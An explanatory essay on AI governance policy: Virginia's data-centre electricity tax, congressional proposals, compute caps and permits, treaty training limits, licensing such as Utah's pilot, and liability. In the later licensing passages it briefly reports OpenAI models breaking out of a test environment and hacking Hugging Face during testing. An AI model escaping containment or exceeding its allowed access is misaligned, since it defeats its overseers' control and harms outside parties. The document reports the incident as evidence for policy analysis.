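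This refund makes the tax less effective at reducing harm. Data centres reach the $600 million limit when they use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they used twice as much, the refund would cut the average charge to about 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the tax rate would fall as the strain on the grid grew. National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026) infers from the refund and the two-year limit that lawmakers wanted to balance the budget, not to discourage data centres. Lawmakers also kept a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, which costs the state about $1.9 billion a year according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). That is about three times the most the new tax can add to the budget.

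The rate is also small. Suppose a copy that costs $10 a day to run uses one kilowatt continuously. The tax would add 26 cents a day, which in the break-even model would reduce the number of copies from 10,000 to about 9,500. If running costs were falling fivefold a year, that fall would cancel the tax's effect within a week.

Revenue came in slowly at first, even though the tax was collected through existing utility bills. The state expected about $100 million for July and August but collected about $26 million (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). Officials blamed older payment systems at some utilities and expected the rest to follow, according to WVTF's *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (2026). Collections then sped up, reaching $91.4 million over the first four months, including $66.5 million in October (Schmidt,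 2026, *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*). The state still projected $600 million for the full year.

Virginia is using some of the revenue to lower health insurance costs for 200,000 people, and Yancey (2026) warns in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* that this could give the state a stake in seeing more data centres built.

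### Proposals in Congress

Most of the main proposals in Congress are also meant mainly to raise or redistribute money. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressives' plans to tax tokens and data centres' energy use, and names Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading supporter of taxing the industry. One bill would tax tokens to create jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. The money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

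Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies. The shares would go into a public investment fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Faivre and Cen describe a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures.

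The energy tax is the closest of these proposals to a corrective tax. A token tax would discourage some use of AI, whether or not that use is harmful. A one-time tax on shares would not change the cost of running another copy, although it could spread the gains from AI more widely.

### Setting a rate for catastrophic risk

A regulator cannot estimate how much another AI system adds to the risk of catastrophe the way it can estimate what another data centre will cost the local grid. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) addresses a related question. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when assessing safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person.

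The amount worth spending also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones first makes a rough calculation from three cautious figures:

- *Effectiveness:* a 1% increase in spending reduces the risk by 0.01% of its current level, which gives a factor of 0.01.
- *Risk:* AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction over the next two decades.
- *Value of life:* $10 million is about 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000.

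If s is the share of GDP to spend each year, then s/(1 − s) = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so s is about 1.8%.

Jones then builds a fuller model. Its main case assumes a 1% risk over ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65% of them. In 33%, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. These results count only the lives of people alive today, and giving weight to future generations would increase the amount worth spending.

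However, none of these figures is a tax rate. A corrective tax should equal the extra harm from one more unit of AI activity, but the risk in Jones's model depends only on how much society spends on safety, not on the amount of AI, because Jones assumes that developers will build it anyway. The same spending could be right whether one training run caused all the danger or every use of AI added a little. In the first case the tax should be huge for that run and zero for everything else, while in the second it should be a small charge on every use.

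Suppose a regulator knew that a training run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone in the United States. At $10 million per life for 340 million people, the expected harm would be $34 billion. If the chance were 1 in a million, the expected harm would be $3.4 billion. If the run produced a system that made others safer, the right policy might be a subsidy. Regulators cannot yet reliably distinguish these cases, even when they know the size of the training run.

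Governments could also pay for safety without taxing AI. A government could raise 1 per cent of US GDP, roughly $290 billion, from income taxes. That is nearly 500 times what Virginia expects to collect in a year. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, but does not answer the question.

### Harmless uses and a handful of firms

A compute tax charges the same for an hour of weather forecasting as for an hour of writing ransomware. Suppose that in the earlier example, half of the deployments at every level of value each do 60 in harm and the other half do none. The average harm is still 30, so a tax of 30 on every deployment still raises the total benefit to society from 800 to 1,250. But it prevents 15 harmless deployments and allows 15 harmful ones that do more harm than they are worth. A tax of 60 on only the harmful half would raise the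 total to 1,700, so the uniform tax achieves half of the possible gain.

Crime makes the problem worse. If an AI copy costs $10 a day to run, a daily tax of $4 would stop an honest copy that earns $12 a day but not one that steals $15.

Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for systems that perform well on safety tests. This would give firms a reason to make their systems safer, although some might learn to pass the tests without reducing the danger. That problem matters least for a tax on electricity use, because a kilowatt-hour puts the same strain on a local grid whatever it powers.

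It may also be easier to regulate the leading developers directly than to tax them. Taxes are especially useful when thousands of firms have different costs that a regulator could not learn. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could inspect each one, find out what its safeguards cost and require particular ones. A tax also has a serious weakness when the harm would be irreversible, because a company that expects large profits might pay it and continue. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may even treat payment as moral permission.

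This objection is persuasive for the training of leading models, but less so for electricity and everyday use, which involve far more companies and customers. Direct regulation would also require expert inspectors, and a tax on the industry could help pay for them.

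## Capping the amount of AI

A tax lets a company keep adding more AI as long as it pays, but a cap does not. This matters most when harm rises sharply once the amount of AI passes some threshold, because a tax on each extra unit does not guarantee that the amount will stay below it.

Suppose, in the break-even model, that disaster becomes likely above 3,000 copies. When a copy costs $10 a day to run, a daily tax of $10 per copy stops the spread at 2,500. If the running cost then halves, the same tax lets the number rise to about 4,400. A government that saw this coming could raise the tax to $15, but one that noticed late would already have passed the threshold. A cap of 2,500 holds at either running cost. If owners can trade permits, only the permit price changes, from $10 a day to $15. A tax fixes the price and leaves the amount uncertain, while a cap fixes the amount and leaves the price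 uncertain. (The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 when each is preferable.)

Nobody knows the threshold at which AI becomes dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. The institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, therefore proposes limits far below the level of the leading models, even though it does not think those models have crossed that threshold. Such caution makes sense if the harm would be irreversible. But the lower the limit, the more useful AI people give up, and the institute concedes that a limit set too low would waste a great deal.

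### What to count

Most proposals limit the compute used in a single training run, measured by the number of operations (individual calculations) the chips perform. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Inspectors can also check the number by monitoring the chips. However, it is only a rough guide to danger, because better data or algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a dispute over whether to count only the compute for initial training or also the compute for later refinement and for running the finished model.

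A government could instead cap total compute by counting chips, which is easiest at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company (ASML) makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines, another (TSMC) makes almost all advanced processors, and three make the specialised memory that AI chips need.

A freeze on data centres is a cruder cap on total compute. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would ban building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passes a list of AI laws. The bill covers sites above 20 megawatts, according to Heffernan's hostile commentary, *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*. The Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium that November, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). New York's governor has announced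 a one-year moratorium there, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*. Much of the support for these measures comes from people worried about electricity bills and noise, so any limit on AI itself is partly a side effect.

Capping the number of running copies would limit copying most directly, but copies are hard to count because a company can start and stop them in seconds and one set of chips can serve many users at once. Inspectors could more easily measure the computing power available to run copies. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of the compute used to run models among the things countries might verify.

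Finally, a cap can limit the speed of growth. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents "Plan A", a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes the plan's rule that total production of robots and compute may increase no more than fourfold a year. That still allows roughly a thousandfold increase in five years. By 2032 the US cap would equal 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of about 20 million leading AI chips worldwide.

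A growth cap therefore gives safety researchers more time without setting a final ceiling. It also lets chips accumulate, and the review discusses a worry that this would make any race after the agreement collapsed faster and more dangerous. The reviewer is less sure, because people might by then know more about how to make AI safe.

### Trading permits

A cap says how much of an activity is allowed but not who should do it. Tradable permits let firms settle that among themselves.

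Suppose two firms each use 100 units of compute, and a government wants to reduce the total from 200 to 150. The first firm can save a unit for $10 by improving its software. The second would lose $40 of business for each unit it gave up. If the government orders each firm to cut 25 units, the total cost is 25 × $10 + 25 × $40 = $1,250. If the first firm cuts all 50 units, the total cost is $500.

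As with a tax, the government can get the cheaper result without knowing either firm's costs, by giving each firm 75 permits and letting them trade. Both firms gain from trading at any price between $10 and $40. At $25, the first firm cuts 50 units for $500 and sells its 25 spare permits for $625, a net gain of $125. The second pays $625 for those permits instead of losing $1,000 of business.

Trading permits works well when each permitted unit does the same harm whoever uses it, as with power from a shared grid. It would be a poor way to limit dangerous training runs. If the danger comes from one very large run, a firm could buy its rivals' permits and use them all for that run. A fixed limit on the size of each run avoids this problem because firms can't buy permits to exceed it.

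Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) explain in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that, under Plan A, governments would auction tradable permits to build compute or robots and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". They regard this as equivalent to taxing such hardware and paying a basic income, but harder to evade because firms have to pay before they build. In the scenario, a robot permit costs around $200,000 in 2032 and the dividend is $45,000.

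Countries would first have to agree on how to divide the total, which the reviewer expects to be the hardest part to negotiate. A robot limit based on population would shrink China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had.

### The AI Cap-and-Trade proposal

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits to reduce emissions and to help academics and small companies compete with firms that can afford vast numbers of chips. They do not aim to prevent loss of control, though they do worry about a few companies controlling very capable AI. Their scheme covers the power that large AI companies use to run models for customers. It exempts training because they fear a general cap would damage research.

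Each company would receive A = O × B × C free permits a year, where O is the amount of computation it performs, B is a benchmark for the power each unit of computation should need, and C is an adjustment the authority can use to reward clean energy or punish past violations. Companies could sell spare permits or save them for later years, and would face heavy penalties for exceeding their allowance.

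Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation, the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computation, and C is 1. Each company receives 100 permits. If the more efficient company needs only 80, it can sell 20 to the other, which needs 120.

Despite its name, this scheme does not firmly cap the total. If both companies doubled their computation, the formula would eventually give them twice as many permits. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, which they think will reduce total computation. But if the benchmark falls only as fast as the power each computation needs, companies can compute as much as before.

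They also prove that permits reduce computation in a simple model. A company chooses how much computation, x, to use. Its AI's errors are proportional to 1/xᵏ, so more computation reduces them, but each unit costs a. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If each unit also requires a permit worth b, the best choice always falls, to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to about 7.

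This shows that companies use less of something when it costs more, so a tax of b would have the same effect. The model takes the permit price as given and treats each company's allowance as fixed, which leaves out companies' incentive to compute more to get more permits. The proposal could plausibly encourage efficiency, but it would not reliably limit the number of AI copies, because a more efficient company can run more copies on the same power.

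### Treaty limits on training

Proposals aimed at preventing catastrophe mostly limit training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early example. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight later proposals, four of which give specific limits. The table adds a US bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

| Proposal | Training banned above (operations) | Approval, licence or monitoring above | Computing speed banned above (operations per second) |
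|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | None |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | None given | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵, until new safety rules exist | None given | None |

The limits on training runs range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that the largest runs already use close to 10²⁷, so a limit at that level would stop developers from using much more. A limit of 10²⁴ would be far stricter, since a run of that size costs only about a million dollars.

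*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, but devices built into the chips might later do some of the inspectors' work. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, by disrupting the project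 that broke the rules.

The agreement could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once several conditions are met, including that researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is still unclear which conditions should end such an agreement. Without a clear test, governments might keep a harmful ban too long or abandon a useful one too soon.

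The Sanders–Casar bill would act sooner but only within the United States. Landes explains in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems above its limit until a new federal department had written safety rules. Heffernan reports that the pause would also forbid modifying such systems. Read literally, that could stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault.

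Casar wants to pair the pause with a treaty with China that both sides can verify, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. The politics have become more favourable, but neither the pause nor the treaty is likely soon. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported slower AI development, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. But President Trump has called the danger a hoax and told the United Nations that he wants no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

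### Could inspectors find the chips?

A lower limit leaves a larger margin of safety but is harder to enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days and 10,000 just over one day. Those 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, largely because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Satellites could therefore miss a site that could break a 10²⁴ FLOP limit within two weeks.

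Enforcing the lower limit would depend on sales records, informants and inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres. But inspectors must first know where the chips are. Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million might still be untraced after further work. Both are more optimistic about tracking new chips and monitoring known sites, though they consider only whether these are technically possible, not whether governments would allow them.

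### Better algorithms loosen the cap

A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If a secret site now needs 10,000 chips to be dangerous, it would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four, when it would be almost invisible from outside.

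Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed sevenfold. A compute tax has the same weakness.

Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how Plan A would address this. If production of consumer hardware were on track to roughly double, governments might require permits for consumer chips or have manufacturers redesign them so that they cannot train AI.

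Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could monitor compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only methods on an approved list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance but does not settle which research to prohibit, and a vague boundary would be hard to enforce fairly. Monitoring a small group of experts would also become less effective as AI systems learn to do the research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that widespread access to such systems would make the restrictions harder to verify.

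Plan A instead requires companies to publish their algorithms. A company then gains little by racing to discover a better one, because its rivals can copy it. But a secret project can copy it too, which makes finding hidden chips even more important.

### Permits and the largest firms

Permits could protect the companies that already dominate AI. If a government distributes permits according to past use, the largest firms receive the most, and newcomers have to buy from competitors who may not want to sell. Bornstein and Bedi's formula also favours large firms, because it depends on current computation. They argue that equal shares would force popular services to turn customers away, and that small, efficient companies could earn money by selling permits.

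Auctioning the permits is better, because established firms also have to pay and the public receives the money. Rich firms could still outbid others, so a government might also need to limit how many permits one company can hold.

A limit on each training run gives established companies a different advantage. Small developers who never come near the limit are unaffected, but Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models that already exceed it. Established companies could go on selling those models while newcomers could not train equivalents. The draft does let others refine existing models with up to 10²³ operations, but this helps competitors only if they can get the weights, as they can for open-weight models.

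### Models that already exist

A cap on training does not limit the number of copies of existing models, and owners can use more copies as the cost of running them falls.

Scher and colleagues deliberately cap training but not the use of existing models. They want to halt development before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. If such a system already existed, governments would have to control its use as well, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. Since their November 2025 draft, existing models have done harm that a training cap could not have prevented. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. That was far from a global catastrophe, but it weakens the case for leaving the use of existing models uncapped.

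A cap on total compute would limit both the training and use of AI, but the number of AI copies could still grow. If better software each year tripled the number of copies of a given ability that a chip could run, nine times as many could run after two years, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

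## Licensing AI before release

Under a licensing scheme, an authority examines a particular developer, system or use before allowing it to go ahead. The authority can therefore distinguish between a safe system and a dangerous one of the same size, whereas a cap on the amount of AI treats them alike.

The case for licensing is strongest when nobody could undo the harm or pay for it. Taxes and lawsuits make the responsible company pay, which is of little use if the harm exceeds everything the company owns. Governments require approval for new drugs partly for this reason. The moment before release is especially important for AI because a system can reach millions of users within days, and nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them.

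Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how often it would catch a dangerous system. Suppose a new model would bring its users $10 million of benefits a day but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, and a 30-day review costs users $300 million. If the review catches the danger half the time, it prevents $500 million of expected harm and is worthwhile. If it catches it only a tenth of the time, it prevents $100 million, which is less than the review costs.

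### What governments could license

A government could license models, developers, uses or the companies that supply compute.

Licences for models usually apply above some threshold of compute or ability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sees two problems with such thresholds. Developers update their models almost weekly, so it is unclear what counts as a new model. A fixed threshold also soon covers ordinary systems. Ball expects any ability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $100 million to reach today would cost $1 million in two years, and small firms would need licences too.

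Ball would rather regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, including their security, their research practices and the systems they use internally. This would cover harm that happens before release. OpenAI was still testing the models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a licence required only for release might not have prevented the attack.

Licensing AI for particular uses lets regulators who already know a field, such as medicine or road transport, decide what AI may do there. But criminals will not apply for a licence, and Ball thinks rules about uses are not enough on their own.

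Finally, a government could require cloud companies to get a licence before renting out large amounts of compute, on condition that they check their customers or protect the weights they store. Ball mentions a milder version, in which data centres get building permits more easily if they meet strict cybersecurity standards. These licences would not cover anyone who uses their own machines.

### Utah's staged pilot

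Utah is letting one company's AI prescribe acne medicine on a trial basis. Nolla Health began offering the prescriptions on 5 October 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A patient scans their face with an app and enters their medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses from eight medicines applied to the skin, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Utah normally lets only doctors and some other clinicians prescribe, but it has waived that rule for Nolla for a year and could extend the pilot for two more.

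Human oversight decreases in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions directly, and doctors review all of them afterwards, once a week.
3. From then on, doctors check a sample of at least 10% each month.

According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can advance only if the reviewing doctors agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the AI has stopped every time it encountered a patient it was not allowed to treat, such as a child or someone who is pregnant. The state must then approve the move. After a severe injury or critical system failure, Nolla must tell regulators within 24 hours and return to full review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently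 Asked Questions*.

The office says that this agreement does not give Nolla a licence, because the state can end it at any time for any reason. In economic terms it still works like a licence, because Nolla needed official permission to start and can lose that permission. Patients keep their right to sue, and Nolla must carry insurance or show that it can cover claims itself.

The stages limit how many people a fault can reach before someone notices it, but they cannot rule out rare faults. If an error affected 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases among the first 100. Even if none of the first 500 patients were affected, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be far too high for a system whose failure could kill thousands of people.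 Utah's office accepts this reasoning and is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

An earlier pilot shows that it matters whom the authority consults. In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, but it removed two drugs from the list and tightened the test for reducing oversight from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of drugs. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

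Over five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended and wanted more information about the rest, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Nolla would need 95%, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. TechTarget also quotes Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warning about "scope creep". Once people have accepted an AI tool, its maker may be able to change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again.

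### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and include the models behind most chatbots. Their developers must document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

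Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the maximum would be more than €9 billion.

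The EU's system is supervision rather than licensing, because a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet their duties. Under the code, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It must send the Commission a safety report by the time the model goes on the market, but it does not have to wait for a reply. A slow regulator would therefore delay a model's release under a licensing system but not under the EU's.

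The Commission also prefers to begin with discussion. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with developers the "first tool of choice" and formal powers an option when talks are not enough. The Commission first used those powers on 29 August, when it sent developers legally binding requests for information. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training material, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

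### Rules in the United States and China

The United States has no federal licence for AI models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before other organisations can use them. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an early draft would have made the reviews compulsory and a later one allowed 90 days. The final order makes the reviews voluntary and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

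In practice, the difference may be smaller. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That would be accurate if developers believed they would suffer for refusing, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they do. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had finalised the details in August but had still not published them in September. Conner noted in October that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

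State laws have mostly required disclosure. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not need the state's permission to release a model. New York passed a similar law later that year.

China comes closer to a true licence. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment focuses heavily on political content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model could not help with a cyberattack or escape human control. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

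### The case against licensing

Critics of licensing worry about delay, about established companies gaining an advantage, and about regulators who know less than the firms they license.

Delaying a model's release can make people less safe. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. If a regulator keeps such a model from everyone, the people who could use it to fix those flaws have to wait too. To avoid this, the US order lets selected organisations use a model before its general release. However, it gives no public criteria for choosing them, and the government helps choose. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who fears that officials could use this influence against companies they dislike. The danger would be greater under a compulsory licence,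 because a hostile official could block a release.

Licences can also protect established companies from competition. A $5 million application would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion project but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Large companies can also afford to lobby over the tests, and may end up with tests that suit their own methods. Exempting small projects would help, although Ball's objection to fixed thresholds applies here too.

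Lack of knowledge is the most serious problem. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. More staff would help, but Ball points out that even the researchers who build these systems do not fully understand them. A regulator might have to refuse every advanced model if it demanded proof of safety, but it might approve a dangerous one if it accepted weaker evidence.

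Licensing is still easier than a corrective tax in some cases. To set the tax, a government has to estimate how much harm a system will do, whereas for a licence it only has to judge whether the risk is too high. That judgement is easier when the risk is clearly above or below the limit. For systems near the limit, the regulator would be guessing under either policy.

### Ball's private certifiers

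Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and proposes that a public commission license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies and submit to a yearly audit. In return, people could not sue the developer for harm caused by someone else's misuse of its models. They could still sue if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if a system it was using internally escaped and caused harm.

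Competition among certifiers is meant to keep costs down and encourage better ways of testing. Some certifiers could specialise, for example in open-weight models. But developers might also choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a careless certifier's licence, which would end the legal protection of all its clients. Each client would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. But careful clients would lose their protection too, and if one certifier covered most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence.

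Certifiers would also need experts, many of whom would come from AI companies and might own shares in them. Ball suggests making these experts sell their shares and limiting how many of a certifier's staff can come from the industry.

The protection from lawsuits can leave victims with little compensation. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to steal $50 million, spends most of it and has $1 million left. If the developer was careless but not grossly negligent, the victims can recover at most that $1 million. To soften this effect, Ball suggests that the protection could apply only to incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or that courts could presume a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise.

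The proposal's greatest weakness as a safeguard against catastrophe is that developers can decline to take part. A company that expects to pay $5 million in damages for misuse will not spend $20 million on certification to avoid them. A start-up with few assets has little to lose in court, even if its model is as dangerous as a large company's. Ball thinks giving developers the choice is a useful test of whether certification works better than existing law, but the developers who most need an audit may be the ones who refuse it.

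Representative Lori Trahan proposes a stricter version, with compulsory outside audits for the largest AI companies, in remarks quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Private organisations accredited by the government would work inside those companies and call in federal or state authorities if they found serious failings.

### Once the weights are public

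For an open-weight model, a licence is most useful just before publication. Because users can remove a model's safeguards, a regulator should test it without them and consider what further training could add. If a model modified in these ways would be too dangerous, the regulator can refuse permission to publish it, though this would somewhat limit research and competition. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed their extra risks, but thought this could change as models improved.

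After a developer publishes a model's weights, withdrawing the licence can stop the developer from hosting the model or releasing new versions, but it does not delete copies people have already downloaded. The European Commission's power to order a recall has the same limit. The EU code of practice implicitly accepts this, since the developer's duty to protect the weights from theft ends once they are published.

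Licences for particular uses still work on anyone who wants to operate openly. A company that wanted to prescribe drugs in Utah with an open-weight model would need the state's permission, just as Nolla did. Licensed cloud companies could also refuse to run a model that a regulator had rejected. Neither measure would stop a criminal who runs the model on a private machine.

Chips that inspect the calculations they perform could in principle block such uses, and would spare open-weight developers monitoring they cannot do. But Ball warns that this would build a security weakness into every advanced AI chip and might let governments watch everything people do with the chips. It could also drive users to an underground market, and people can already run fairly sophisticated models on ordinary home computers.

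## Liability and insurance

Liability applies only after someone suffers harm, whereas a licensing authority has to judge an AI system before anyone knows what it will do. Like a tax on harm, the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to prevent harm and lets it choose the cheapest way to do so.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability suits AI better than a tax does. Climate policy needs a tax because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a flood to one power station. With AI, he argues, regulators cannot measure how much danger a particular model adds, but victims can often identify the system that hurt them.

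### Damages as a price on risk

Suppose each deployment in the earlier example might cause an accident that does 500 in harm to outsiders. The provider can make an accident less likely by spending money on testing.

| Spending on testing | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Testing plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 4% | 20 | 30 |
| 25 | 2% | 10 | 35 |

Spending 10 is best for society because it gives the lowest total. Under strict liability, the provider pays for its testing and for every accident, so its own cost equals the total in the last column and it spends 10. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes the general problem as choosing the level of care x that minimises x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm.

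Under a negligence rule, a provider owes damages only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts require it to spend 10 on care, it will spend 10 under this rule too, because it then owes nothing, whereas if it spends nothing it can expect to pay 50 in damages.

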